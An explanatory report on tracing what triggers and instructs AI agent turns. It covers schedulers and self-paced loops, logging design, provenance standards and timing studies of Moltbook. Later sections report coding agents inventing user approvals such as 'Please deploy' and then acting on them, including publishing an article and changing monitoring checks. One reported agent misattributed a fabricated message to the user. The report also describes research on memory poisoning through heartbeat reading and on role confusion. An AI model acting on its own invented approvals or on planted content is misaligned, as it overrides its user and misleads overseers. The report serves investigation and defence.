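When a request includes an interval, Claude converts the request to a cron entry, and the scheduler starts each run. The scheduler checks every second for tasks that are due, but if Claude is busy, it waits for Claude to finish. If several runs fall due during one long turn, Claude Code runs the prompt once when the turn ends and skips the rest.

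When a loop has no interval, Claude ends each pass by calling ScheduleWakeup with either a delay or `stop: true`, which ends the loop. If it does neither, the 20-minute fallback described earlier applies. If Claude doesn't schedule another wake-up during the fallback turn either, Claude Code ends the loop.

A person can't call ScheduleWakeup directly, so a call to it in the log is good evidence that the model set the time. A missing call is harder to interpret. Claude may have considered the work finished but failed to say so through the tool, or it may have forgotten to schedule the next turn. In either case, the harness caused the fallback turn.

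When someone asks for a self-paced loop and the Monitor tool is available, Claude may replace the timer with a background script whose lines of output trigger the later turns. Claude chooses this arrangement, but the timing depends on what the script monitors.

Among common product features, the self-paced loop comes closest to autonomous self-prompting. The model has a documented way to stop, and it normally has to make a tool call to continue. The loop usually falls short of self-prompting because a person wrote the prompt.

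A bare `/loop` comes closer still to self-prompting. Its built-in maintenance prompt covers unfinished work from the conversation. If Claude ended its last turn by naming a next step, and takes that step after a wake-up it scheduled, its own output supplied both the instruction and the decision to continue. That turn is self-prompted but not autonomous, because a person typed `/loop` and the built-in prompt included an instruction to continue unfinished work. A project can also replace the built-in prompt with a file called `loop.md`. Edits to that file take effect on the next pass, so an investigator should check what it contained at the time.

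The opening command limits what anyone can claim about the turns that follow. If a person typed `/loop check whether CI passed` (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of code changes) and Claude checked twelve times before stopping, Claude chose when to check and when to stop, but the person set the task. A stronger claim would require behavior the command didn't cover, such as Claude starting an essay about its own memory on the seventh pass. The next places to look for an explanation would be the system prompt, the project's instruction files and Claude's earlier outputs.

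### How people misread timers

The fallback wake-up is easy to miss, as in this invented log of a self-paced loop:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | A person types `/loop check whether CI passed` |
| 14:02 | Claude books a wake-up in 10 minutes |
| 14:12 | Claude checks again and books a wake-up in 30 minutes |
| 14:42 | Claude checks again, finds that the tests have passed and books nothing |
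| 15:02 | Claude checks again and books nothing |

Claude Code's fallback triggered the last turn, and the loop ended when Claude scheduled nothing for the second time. A reader who knew that the loop was self-paced might wrongly count that turn as one Claude chose. A more careful reader might notice that no tool call had scheduled it and wrongly conclude that a person had intervened.

A model can add entries to a cron table itself, though people often assume that a person made them all. Claude can add a task with CronCreate without asking the user for permission. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes a similar tool for managing jobs in the Hermes agent. A job's name and schedule alone don't show who created it, even if it looks like something a person set up, such as a "Morning brief" that runs at seven every day.

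Inferring that the timer was Claude's idea is just as risky, because Claude also creates the entry when someone asks for a reminder or a fixed-interval loop. To find out whose idea it was, the investigator has to trace the job's ID to the call that created the job and read the messages before that call. A pending wake-up in a self-paced loop is also easy to misread, because Claude Code's task list shows it as a one-off task, much like a reminder.

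A scheduled task may call the model later than its listed time. To spread the load on its servers, Anthropic delays most recurring tasks by up to half the time between runs, to a maximum of 30 minutes. In one of Anthropic's examples, a task set for 7 and 37 minutes past the hour runs at 21 and 51 minutes past. Someone who looked for calls only at the listed times might wrongly rule out the timer.

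The chat window can also hide the trigger. OpenClaw omits heartbeat prompts from the history in its web chat and control panel, so the agent may appear to bring something up spontaneously. The underlying transcript can still contain the prompts. In Hermes, a reader may mistake the timer's prompt for something a person wrote, because it enters the conversation as a plain user message, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

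## Logging the trigger and author of every turn

Much of the evidence about what triggered a turn soon disappears, because schedulers delete finished jobs, and both people and models edit instruction files. Anyone who expects to make or check a claim about self-prompting needs a log that records the trigger and instructions at the time of each call.

### One record for each call

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of agent logging, counts a log as covering individual calls only if it records the boundaries of each one. Records of whole runs or of messages between agents aren't enough. A single overnight run may contain forty turns, some triggered by a person and others by a timer, so every call needs the minimum record.

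| Field | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|
| Call ID and parent call ID | Linking two turns because they sit next to each other in the transcript |
| Trigger type | Taking a timer's prompt for a person's message because both have the label "user" |
| Who created the trigger, and in which call | Crediting the model with a wake-up that the harness set, or the owner with one that the model booked |
| Exact text sent to the model | Missing an instruction that the chat window hides |
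| Source of each part of that text | Treating a line from a web page or a file as the model's own idea |
| Raw output with its stop token | Mistaking a turn that the harness cut off for one that the model ended |
| Model version and sampling settings | Blaming the prompt for a change in behaviour when the provider had switched models |
| Hashes of configuration and memory files, with the last editor of each | Reading today's file as if it were the one the model received |

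The parent is the call that led to this one. The model usually created the trigger during that call, but not always. When Claude Code sets its fallback wake-up, the harness creates the trigger, and the parent is the pass in which Claude scheduled no wake-up. Call IDs have to be unique across sessions. According to Anthropic, resuming a session restores most of its unexpired scheduled tasks, so a call on Thursday may have its parent in a session that someone closed on Tuesday.

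The log should record the exact text of the request as it left the harness, because a file on disk may differ from what the model received. For example, Claude Code truncates a `loop.md` file after 25,000 bytes, so Claude would never receive an instruction past that point. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, an agent-auditing framework that saves both the context the harness assembles before each call and the request it sends to the provider. TRACE also logs when the harness selects and inserts a memory, and the wording it uses.

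Each part of the context needs a simple tag identifying its source: a person, a developer's fixed text, a named file, a tool result, an outside document or an earlier output of the model. The tag for an earlier output also needs the call ID. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) usefully limits the record to material that entered the context, rather than everything the agent could have looked up.

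Raw output matters because a tidied version may omit the evidence an investigator needs. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), the researchers' log recorded each refused tool call without the arguments the model had supplied. For ten days of measurements, they could see that a required field was missing but not where the model had put it instead. In a call to a scheduling tool, the arguments are the delay and the prompt, both of which an investigator needs to study self-prompting.

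Some designs deliberately leave out the model's reasoning text. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does so because reasoning traces vary between providers and raise privacy concerns, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. This does little harm here if the harness discards the reasoning after each call. But if the harness sends the reasoning back in the next call, the reasoning may be the instruction for that call, and the log would be missing the most important text.

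The log should record both the model name the harness requested and the one the provider reported, as TRACE's log does, since a provider may change the model behind a name. It should also record sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is), so that someone can rerun the call under similar conditions.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. If the contents change, so does the hash. The hash doesn't show what the old file contained, so the harness also needs to keep a copy of each version.

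### Why the harness has to write it

The model can't fill in most of these fields. Its context may not include the timer's settings, the name of the person who edited a file or the ID of the previous call. An agent that kept its own log could also leave things out, and an agent that knew about the logging might behave differently. TRACE logs through a harness extension that the agent doesn't see.

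Ordinary software can also get this wrong. In the database study, the script that launched the experiments once reported 48 completed runs in a minute when none had run. Another of its logs named the wrong model provider for some runs. The script had logged what it requested rather than what happened, so the researchers analyzed a separate record of events within each run. The equivalent here is to write the record where the request leaves the harness and the response comes back.

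A log can still include the agent's own account as a second record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a design in which the agent writes down its steps and reasons while three independent programs capture its tool traffic, shell commands and file changes. After the session, another program, rather than the agent, compares the two records and scores how well they match.

People often just ask the model why it did something. The model answers by running a new computation on the text so far, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever produced the original behaviour. The model may construct a plausible explanation from the behaviour alone. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes models whose reports about their own state changed with the framing while their functional state stayed the same.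 Asking for an explanation alongside a decision may also change the decision, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026).

Other results are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations helped other models predict their behaviour on average, though about 7% of explanations from frontier models and about 15% from two small models misled every predictor. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input in a way that changed their own answer. Larger models succeeded more often, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate. So self-explanations carry information, and they may improve as models grow.

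But these experiments concern how a model responded to input it could see, and a bare "continue" contains no information about what triggered the call. A model's explanation is best treated as a lead. For example, if it mentions a file, the investigator can check whether that file was in the context.

### Tracing an act backwards

With such a log, an investigator can trace an act to its origin by following links to earlier calls. The trigger and the instruction can have different origins, so each needs to be traced separately.

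1. Find the call whose output contains the act.
2. To trace the trigger, look up who created it. If the model did, go to the call in which it did so and repeat. Stop at a person, a fixed schedule or something in the seed.
3. To trace the instruction, go back to the first call and find the text in its context that specified the act. If the model wrote that text, go to the call that produced it and look for earlier text that asked for it. Stop at a person, a schedule's fixed prompt, the seed or an outside source. If nothing in the context asked for it, the instruction began with the model's output in that call.
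4. If a record is missing, stop and write "unknown".

Each step leads to an earlier call, so the trace always ends. The second step is mechanical, but the third takes judgement because source labels show where each part of a context came from, not which part served as the instruction.

The links are worth recording because a plain transcript is hard to diagnose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that message timestamps don't preserve the units that a causal investigation needs, so each reader has to reconstruct them. It cites a 2025 test by Deshpande and colleagues in which the best long-context model correctly located the problems in 11% of 148 expert-annotated agent traces. Newer models will probably do better, but they would still have to infer links that the harness could have recorded.

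The following log is invented. The agent has a memory file, a scheduling tool and an instruction file called `AGENTS.md`, which the harness rereads for every call. The act in question is in the last row, where the agent criticises its own past answers in the middle of the night.

| Call | Time | Parent | Trigger and its creator | Latest instruction and its source | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
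| c1 | 16:00 | None | Message, from a person | "Tidy the release notes" (person) | Requests the notes |
| c2 | 16:01 | c1 | Tool result, which the model requested in c1 | "Tidy the release notes" (person) | Edits the notes |
| c3 | 16:02 | c2 | Tool result, which the model requested in c2 | "Tidy the release notes" (person) | Books a wake-up for 02:00 with the prompt "Review my past answers" |
| c4 | 16:03 | c3 | Tool result, which the model requested in c3 | "Tidy the release notes" (person) | "The notes are done." |
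| c5 | 18:30 | None | Cron job, which the owner created | "Check the build" (cron job) | "The build passed." |
| c6 | 02:00 | c3 | Wake-up, which the model booked in c3 | "Review my past answers" (model, in c3) | Requests the memory file |
| c7 | 02:01 | c6 | Tool result, which the model requested in c6 | "Review my past answers" (model, in c3) | Requests older transcripts |
| c8 | 02:02 | c7 | Tool result, which the model requested in c7 | "Review my past answers" (model, in c3) | "Several of my answers were longer than they needed to be." |

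The trigger chain runs from c8 through c7 and c6 to c3, where the model scheduled the wake-up, and then through c2 and c1 to the person who wanted tidy release notes. The 18:30 cron job is not in the chain, though a reader who had only the times might have suspected it because it is the closest event before the 02:00 call.

The instruction chain goes directly from c8 to c3, where the model wrote "Review my past answers". Someone who stopped tracing there would have a strong case for autonomous self-prompting, because the model scheduled the call and wrote its prompt, and the person had asked for something else entirely.

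The full text of c3 includes `AGENTS.md`, where line 14 reads "After each task, book a review of your past answers for 2 a.m." The log lists the owner as the file's last editor. The owner had already specified the subject and time, so the model was following a standing request when it booked the review. The trace stops at the seed, so the model did not prompt itself to review its answers.

An investigator could easily miss that line. If the owner had deleted it at 22:00, it would not be in the file on disk the next morning or in the context of the 02:00 call. The investigator could find it only by reading the text of the earlier calls, or by noticing that the hash of `AGENTS.md` changed between c5 and c6 and opening the saved copy of the old version. Asking the agent at 02:03 wouldn't help. Its context would show that it had booked the review but not that anyone had asked for one, so it might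 well answer that it had wanted to check its work.

In a variant of the same log, all eight rows are identical, but `AGENTS.md` never contained line 14. The investigator reads the rest of c3's context, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the person's message and the release notes, and finds no mention of reviewing past answers. The scheduling tool's description explains how to book a call and states that the session ends if the model books nothing.

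This time the instruction chain ends with the model's own output in c3, so the 02:00 turn is self-prompted. It also meets the definition of autonomous self-prompting, because the context described a way to stop, the model made a tool call to continue instead, and the log contains no request for the behaviour from a person or the seed. The two cases differ by one line in a file, and the table looks the same in both.

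### Notes that came from somewhere else

A third possibility is that c3's context contained a memory note such as "Good agents review their past answers at night", with the model as its last editor. The trace then has to go back to the call in which the model wrote the note, and to whatever the model had been reading at the time, because the idea may have come from that text rather than from the model itself.

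*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that what an agent reads during a background check can influence its later answers without the user noticing. In OpenClaw and related frameworks, these checks, called heartbeats, run by default in the same session as the user's conversation, so any email or forum post the agent reads during one enters the context it later uses to answer the user. If the agent saves some of this material to its memory file, it can reappear in later sessions with no reliable record of where it came from.

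The researchers tested five agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a closed copy of Moltbook. The agents read false claims during a heartbeat and later received a task related to those claims. When the user never asked the agent to save anything, no false claims reached long-term memory. Agents saved false claims in about 27% of tests after a casual request to jot down anything interesting, and in 91% after an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings. After the explicit request, agents without web search acted on the false claims in a new session in 76% of tests.

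The posts contained ordinary-looking information and recommendations. No hidden command was needed, because a recommendation that an agent saves and later follows functions as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of origin "source laundering".

The experiments used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February would remove heartbeat turns from the transcript when they found nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues argue that the wider problem would remain, because a heartbeat that does find something still shares its context with the user's conversation.

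A log that records only "last editor: model" for a memory note leaves out where the note's content came from. When the model writes to a file, the harness should also store the sources of everything in the context at that moment, and keep those labels attached when it loads the note again. The labels will include too much, because if the context held thirty forum posts, all thirty become possible sources. An investigator can narrow them down by comparing the note's wording with the posts, or by rerunning the call with one of the posts removed.

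### What existing standards record

*PROV DM*, from the web standards body W3C, is a general standard for describing where things come from. Its three basic concepts are entities, such as files or messages; activities, which happen over time; and agents, which bear some responsibility for what happens. A call to a model can be an activity that uses one entity, the context, and generates another, the output.

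PROV fits the trigger question well because its record of an activity's start can name both the trigger and the "starter", the earlier activity that generated the trigger. In the log above, the start of c6 would have the booked wake-up as its trigger and c3 as its starter. PROV also treats starting an activity and supplying its input as separate facts, and a claim about self-prompting depends on the same distinction between trigger and instruction. In one of W3C's examples, an email starts a discussion, and a second statement is needed to record that the discussion also used the email.

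In PROV, the trigger and the starter are both optional, and a start record that gives only a time is valid. PROV also has no built-in vocabulary for language models. *LLMography* (2026) notes that general provenance models don't specify how to represent prompts, responses or corrections.

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for monitoring software. Its *Gen AI* document lists fields for messages, model names, sampling settings and reasons for stopping, but none for what triggered a call or who created the trigger.

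| Field | PROV | OpenTelemetry's GenAI fields |
|---|---|---|
| Call and parent call | Yes | An ID for the response and one for the conversation; parent links come from the general tracing format |
| Trigger type | A trigger, but no list of types | No |
| Creator of the trigger, and in which call | Yes, both optional | No |
| Exact text sent | Only as a generic entity | Yes, if someone switches it on |
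| Source of each part | Yes, if each part has its own record | Roles, a name for the prompt and IDs of retrieved documents |
| Raw output and stop token | Only as a generic entity | Output if switched on, and a reason for stopping |
| Model version and sampling settings | Only as custom attributes | Yes, including requested and reported model |
| File hashes and last editor | Editor and revisions; hashes as custom attributes | No |

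OpenTelemetry traces divide work into spans, and a span's parent is normally the larger operation in which it ran. The parent link for the 02:00 call could therefore point to the scheduler's run instead of the call that booked the wake-up ten hours earlier.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs unless someone opts in, because they are large and often sensitive. Logging software may also truncate them. A company could therefore follow the conventions and have no record of any prompt. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for an agent's ID and version but none for what triggered it. All of these conventions were still in development when OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository, so the list of fields may grow.

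Some researchers have tried to fill the gaps. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend PROV with prompts, responses, model calls and settings such as temperature. They built it for workflows such as metal 3D printing, in which a model's decision about one layer informs its decision about the next. An investigator could use it to trace an output back through the prompts and decisions that preceded it. Its "scheduling data" category covers which processor ran a task, not which timer started it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a session log in which every event must have an ID and a time. Its optional parent field links whole sessions, so it couldn't connect c6 to c3 if both were in the same session.

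To support a claim about self-prompting with logs, a developer could start with OpenTelemetry's fields, turn on content capture, and add custom fields for the trigger, its creator, the source of each part of the context, and the file hashes. PROV's trigger and starter are a reasonable model for the trigger and creator fields.

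## When a model writes the user's next message

People can build ways for a model's words to reach a later turn, such as a scheduled prompt or a to-do file. In 2026, several users of coding agents described a more literal kind of self-prompting, in which the agent wrote a message that read as if the user had typed it and then carried out the instruction in it.

### The reports

Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst typos. Claude listed them and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" Dwyer had switched off the permission checks, so nobody had to approve the deployment.

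On another task, Claude couldn't find all the cheap flights Dwyer wanted and asked whether it should search again. It then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying thanks, commenting on the best fare and promising to check the missing routes by hand.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (Young, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a loop that monitored training runs. Between checks, Claude Code wrote messages that began with "Human:" and acted on them. Some were requests to change the monitoring, and Claude made the changes. Young saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

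A comment under Young's post includes an excerpt from another session. Claude had asked whether to commit its work (save it to the project's history) and update an instruction file. The next event was a notice that a background agent had finished. The words "Yes, please commit" followed, with a detailed answer about the file, and Claude started reading a file. The person interrupted to say they hadn't typed that, and Claude agreed that the message wasn't theirs, whereas it had told Dwyer that he wrote the one in his session. Neither answer is good evidence of who wrote the message, because Claude had only the text of the conversation to go on.

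The browser case is different because the message arrived through the user's input box. In *Claude Hacked Its Own Chat Session. Here's What Happened Next*, ithiria894 describes giving Claude Code a tool for controlling a web browser while the session was open in one of the tabs. Claude found the tab, typed a philosophical question into the chat box and pressed Enter. The harness labelled the question as a user message and notified Claude that the user had sent something new. Claude had introduced itself in the message as "another Claude instance", although there was only one session. Someone reading only the message history could easily have concluded that two instances were talking.

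ithiria894 writes that Claude "figured this out on its own", but the same account includes the request that started it, which was to find its own tab and type into the chat. Claude did choose the subject. ithiria894 also thought that Claude argued harder against its own words when they came back as a user's, but with one session and no comparison, that is only an impression.

These reports are all anecdotes, and none includes a rate. Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not again for months. He also suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something harmful. If he is right, the reports would miss most harmless cases.

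*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a survey of such failures, but it gives little indication of how common this one is. It uses 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to list 23 kinds of failure, and none of them is a model writing the user's message. Its "role boundary violation" category sounds close but covers cases such as an agent that starts editing when its user wanted only advice. The omission doesn't show that the problem is rare, because a post like Dwyer's could count as a different failure, such as taking a consequential step without asking. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 users and found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of the users had experienced it.

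### How a model comes to write the user's part

A chat model learns from dialogues, so it can often continue the user's side as well as its own. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this to make training data in *Magpie*. They gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user message. The model then wrote a question or request like one a person might send, and stopped when it produced an end-of-sequence token. They collected 4 million instructions this way, along with the model's responses. The method worked even when training had masked the user's text, so that the model never directly practiced predicting it. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models still implicitly memorize what users' instructions look like.

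Writing a sensible reply to its own answer seems to be harder for a model. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open-weight models answer questions, then added the marker for a user message and let each model continue. They measured how often the continuation was a genuine follow-up, meaning it reacted to something specific in the conversation. When the models always picked the most likely token, the rate was near zero in most tests. Qwen3.5 models mostly repeated the original question, while gpt-oss models mostly repeated the answer.

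More random sampling made some models write follow-ups more often. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0% to 22% on school maths problems and from 1.5% to 36% on difficult science questions. Cutting off the end of the answer also raised GLM-4.7's rate on the maths problems from 1% to 55%. On instruction-following tasks, adding a closing question such as "What do you think?" raised the rate for gpt-oss-120b from 1.3% to 25.7%, but barely changed it for GLM-4.7 and lowered it for the largest Qwen model.

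Claude had also just asked a closing question in both the flight search and the commit excerpt. But Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't test Claude, and they had to modify the chat templates to put the models in the user's position. Their percentages therefore measure how well a model writes the user's part when put in that position, not how often it starts writing that part by itself.

In an ordinary harness, a model could write the user's next message without any special marker. After finishing its answer, it fails to produce the token that ends its turn and writes "Human:" as ordinary text, followed by a plausible message. The harness gets no signal to stop, so the model goes on to answer that message in the same output. This fits Young's description well.

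The model can also end its answer correctly with a stop token, only for the program drawing the tokens to ignore it or check for a different one. The model then continues the dialogue with a user marker and a user message. This seems less likely on a large commercial service, where such a fault would probably disrupt many conversations at once.

In a third scenario, the model behaves normally but the harness mislabels its input. The harness records some of the model's reasoning, or a report from a sub-agent, as a user message. On the next call, the model receives an instruction labeled "user" and follows it.

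A model may also misread labels that are all correct. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models keep track of who wrote what. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

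Ye and colleagues then applied the classifier to real conversations. When they relabelled users' text as tool output in four open-weight models, the classifier still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text. In a case study of one model, reasoning registered as reasoning just as strongly under user tags as under the correct ones. The style of a passage seemed to matter more than its label. Stating in plain words that text came from the user also made it register more strongly as user text.

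"Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write. If Claude works like the models Ye and colleagues tested, it could treat those words as an instruction from Dwyer even when they appear under the assistant label. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't include Claude or test whether a model mistakes its own assistant text for a user's.

### Is the fault in the harness or the model?

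Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that the harness probably mislabels Claude's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why Claude was so sure that Dwyer had written them. But a model that misread its own text could be just as sure, so Claude's confidence doesn't favour either explanation.

Dwyer later added that people had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. Google's users had described something like it in a forum thread called *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*. These reports make a fault in Claude Code alone a less likely explanation for all the cases. Dwyer also wrote that the problem seems to appear when a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Either the model or the harness could explain this pattern, because a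 model may handle very long contexts badly, and some harnesses, including Codex, rewrite the conversation at about that point.

Another of Dwyer's examples looks more like misreading. Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and then treated its own question as the user's approval.

In the commit excerpt under Young's post, the person's real message has an arrow in front of it, while the false approval has the same round bullet as Claude's other text. The program that drew the screen seems to have treated the approval as Claude's output, which is slight evidence against misfiling. It isn't conclusive, because the harness could display a message one way and label it differently when sending it to the model.

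The most informative explanation from a developer concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user running Opus 4.7 describes an agent that offered options A, B and C. A message the user hadn't sent then appeared, saying "I choose B" in Chinese, and the agent responded to it. The session also contained repeated messages telling the agent that its last response had been interrupted and that it should continue.

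Cursor's staff confirmed two separate faults. Cursor's software was adding the "continue" message even after the agent had finished its reply. The model was also writing out tags from the structure of its prompt, such as "Human:", which made parts of its output look like user messages. Together, the faults produced a loop that used some of the customer's quota. Staff later reported that newer versions had greatly reduced the first fault but that they were still tracking the second. Someone who found the first fault could easily have stopped looking and missed the model's part in the loop.

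Anthropic has described a different harness fault, in which Claude Code kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The fault got past code reviews and automated tests, so it's reasonable to suspect the harness even in a widely used product. But Anthropic attributes forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices to this fault, not messages credited to the wrong person.

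Anthropic has also made two changes to Claude Code. Notices about finished background tasks now include a statement that no human input has occurred, to prevent Claude from acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. In the commit excerpt, the false approval came directly after such a notice. The other change fixed a fault that made Claude Code treat messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks as keyboard input, which meant a timer could approve a pending action in the agent's automatic mode. Neither change shows what happened to Dwyer, but they suggest that fabricated approvals and mislabeled messages were both real problems.

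### The records that would decide it

The model's raw output and the message array (the list of labelled messages that the harness sends with the next call) would usually settle a particular case.

| What happened | Raw output | Message array for the next call |
|---|---|---|
| The model kept writing past its answer | The answer and the invented message, with no stop token between them | The invented message is inside an assistant message |
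| The program ignored a stop token | A stop token after the answer, then a user marker and the invented message | Depends on how the harness divides the output |
| The harness misfiled the model's text | The text appears as reasoning, an ordinary reply or a sub-agent's report | The same text appears as a user message |
| The harness added a message of its own | The text doesn't appear | A user message that matches fixed wording in the code |
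| The model misread correct labels | No invented user message, but a later output treats the model's own words as the user's | The model's words are under "assistant", and no matching user message exists |
| The model used the chat box | A tool call with the text as its argument | The same text appears as a user message |

Two of these can happen together. A model might write "Human: please deploy" in one output and then, on the next call, misread that text as the user's, even though the harness correctly labeled it "assistant". An investigator should therefore check every call between the invented message and the action.

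If "Please deploy" appears in the array for Dwyer's deployment as a separate user message, and Dwyer didn't send it, the harness mislabelled something, and the raw output would show where the words came from. If the words appear only inside an assistant message, his explanation is wrong for that case. A screenshot can't show which of these happened, and a hosted service may return its text without the stop tokens, so some of the evidence may be available only to the provider.

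### Whether this counts as self-prompting

If Claude writes "Please deploy" and requests the deployment tool in the same output, the request isn't self-prompted because there is no later turn yet. If Claude continues the deployment after the tool returns its result, that turn is self-prompted. A later check in Young's loop is also self-prompted if it follows the change that Claude wrote under "Human:".

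If the harness wrongly labels Claude's words as a user message, the next turn is still self-prompted because Claude wrote the instruction. A developer chose the wording of Cursor's "continue" message, so a turn that follows it is self-prompted only if the model had already set out what to do next in its previous reply.

Autonomy is harder to establish. In Dwyer's case, Claude could apparently have ended its reply after listing the typos, which would have returned control to him. If the raw output shows that Claude wrote the instruction and kept the loop going with a tool request, the deployment may be autonomous self-prompting. An investigator would still need to confirm that the context described ending the reply as a way to stop, and that the seed contained no request to deploy. The second check matters because Dwyer had told his agents how to deploy some of his sites, and those instructions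 might also have covered when to deploy.

If the harness turned Claude's reasoning into a user message and made a new call in response, the turn isn't autonomous, because the harness determined that the run would continue. In Young's loop, the changed checks aren't autonomous if a fixed timer started each one. The browser message led to a self-prompted turn, but that turn wasn't autonomous either, because a person had asked Claude to type into the chat.

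Any of these cases could be a bug and still count as self-prompting, because the definition depends on who wrote the instruction and what kept the run going, not on what people wanted from the system. Presumably nobody at Anthropic wanted Claude to approve its own deployments, and Dwyer certainly didn't, but a faulty model can still write an instruction, follow it and continue when it could have stopped. A faulty timer can also do something unintended by sending a fixed prompt at the wrong moment, but that involves no self-prompting.

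## Judging from timestamps when the logs are missing

Outsiders rarely see the logs that would show what called a model. On a public website, they usually see only the posts and their timestamps. The best-known attempt to judge agents from timestamps alone was on Moltbook, the forum where Wilson and colleagues ran their thirteen OpenClaw agents.

### Who could post on Moltbook

Moltbook is a site like Reddit whose rules allow only AI agents to post. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, according to Li. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread quickly, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

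People could also post on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, which held keys for about 1.5 million agents belonging to roughly 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media reported that the exposed system let people post as any agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most famous screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Moltbook added a CAPTCHA in early February, but *When Agents Talk* notes that a person can solve it by hand, or have a model solve it, and then post from a script.

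It was easier for owners to tell their own agent what to post, which needed no security hole. A model would then write the text from a genuine account, so perhaps only the timing would reveal the owner's involvement.

### Li's timing study

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the two weeks to 10 February. The test is whether an agent posts as regularly as its heartbeat, which on Moltbook runs every four hours or more.

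Li measures how evenly an author's posts are spaced with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by the mean interval. Perfectly even spacing scores 0. Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that an agent is running autonomously and a score above 1.0 as a sign that a person is prompting it.

Only 9,838 agents had the five posts needed for a score, so the other 82% could not be classified. Of those with a score, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1.0 and the rest were in between.

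Li also traced six viral themes to the earliest post or comment with matching keywords. The first authors to mention consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all scored above 1.0. The first anti-human post came from an author who scored 0.88. The authors who started the "my human" and secret-language themes had posted too little to be scored.

None of the six themes came from an author with a score below 0.5, and Li concludes that people probably started most of them. This result is weak evidence, because only four of the originators had scores. Four authors picked at random from those with scores would all score 0.5 or higher about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

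Li also compares how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of the site. In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered ten days, anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.14%, which Li explains by saying that the theme needed people to keep it going. "My human" posts also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%, but Li attributes that to a disruption to Moltbook's own instruction file, SKILL.md, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". A theme could therefore become less common for several reasons, including that a fashion had passed. As the suggestion in SKILL.md shows, the request for a behaviour may also be in the seed, whatever the timing looks like.

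In the ten-day data, other signals gave the method some support. For example, irregular posters were more likely to belong to owners with no followers on X. In the fourteen-day data, neither ownership nor the wording of posts had more than a negligible association with timing. Threads started by regular posters drew slightly more comments in the ten-day data, but in the fourteen-day data, threads started by irregular posters drew far more, averaging 24.3 against 14.7. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, warns that errors may remain, and acknowledges that there were no accounts whose true status was known. The shutdown is therefore the main evidence for the method.

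### What the coefficient measures

An agent can follow its timer perfectly and still post unevenly, because it doesn't have to post every time it wakes. Suppose that a timer wakes it every *T* hours, and that on each visit the model posts with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before. The number of visits from one post to the next, *N*, then follows a geometric distribution:

P(*N* = *n*) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ *p*

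The mean of *N* is 1/*p* and its standard deviation is √(1 − *p*)/*p*. The interval between posts is *T* × *N*. Since *T* multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation, it cancels:

CoV = √(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts on 80% of its visits therefore scores 0.45, one that posts on half scores 0.71, and one that posts on a tenth scores 0.95. To stay below 0.5, an agent has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. The less often an agent posts, the less "autonomous" it appears. Agents on Moltbook can often choose not to post. The checklist in the study by Wilson and colleagues, for example, included a post only "if inspired".

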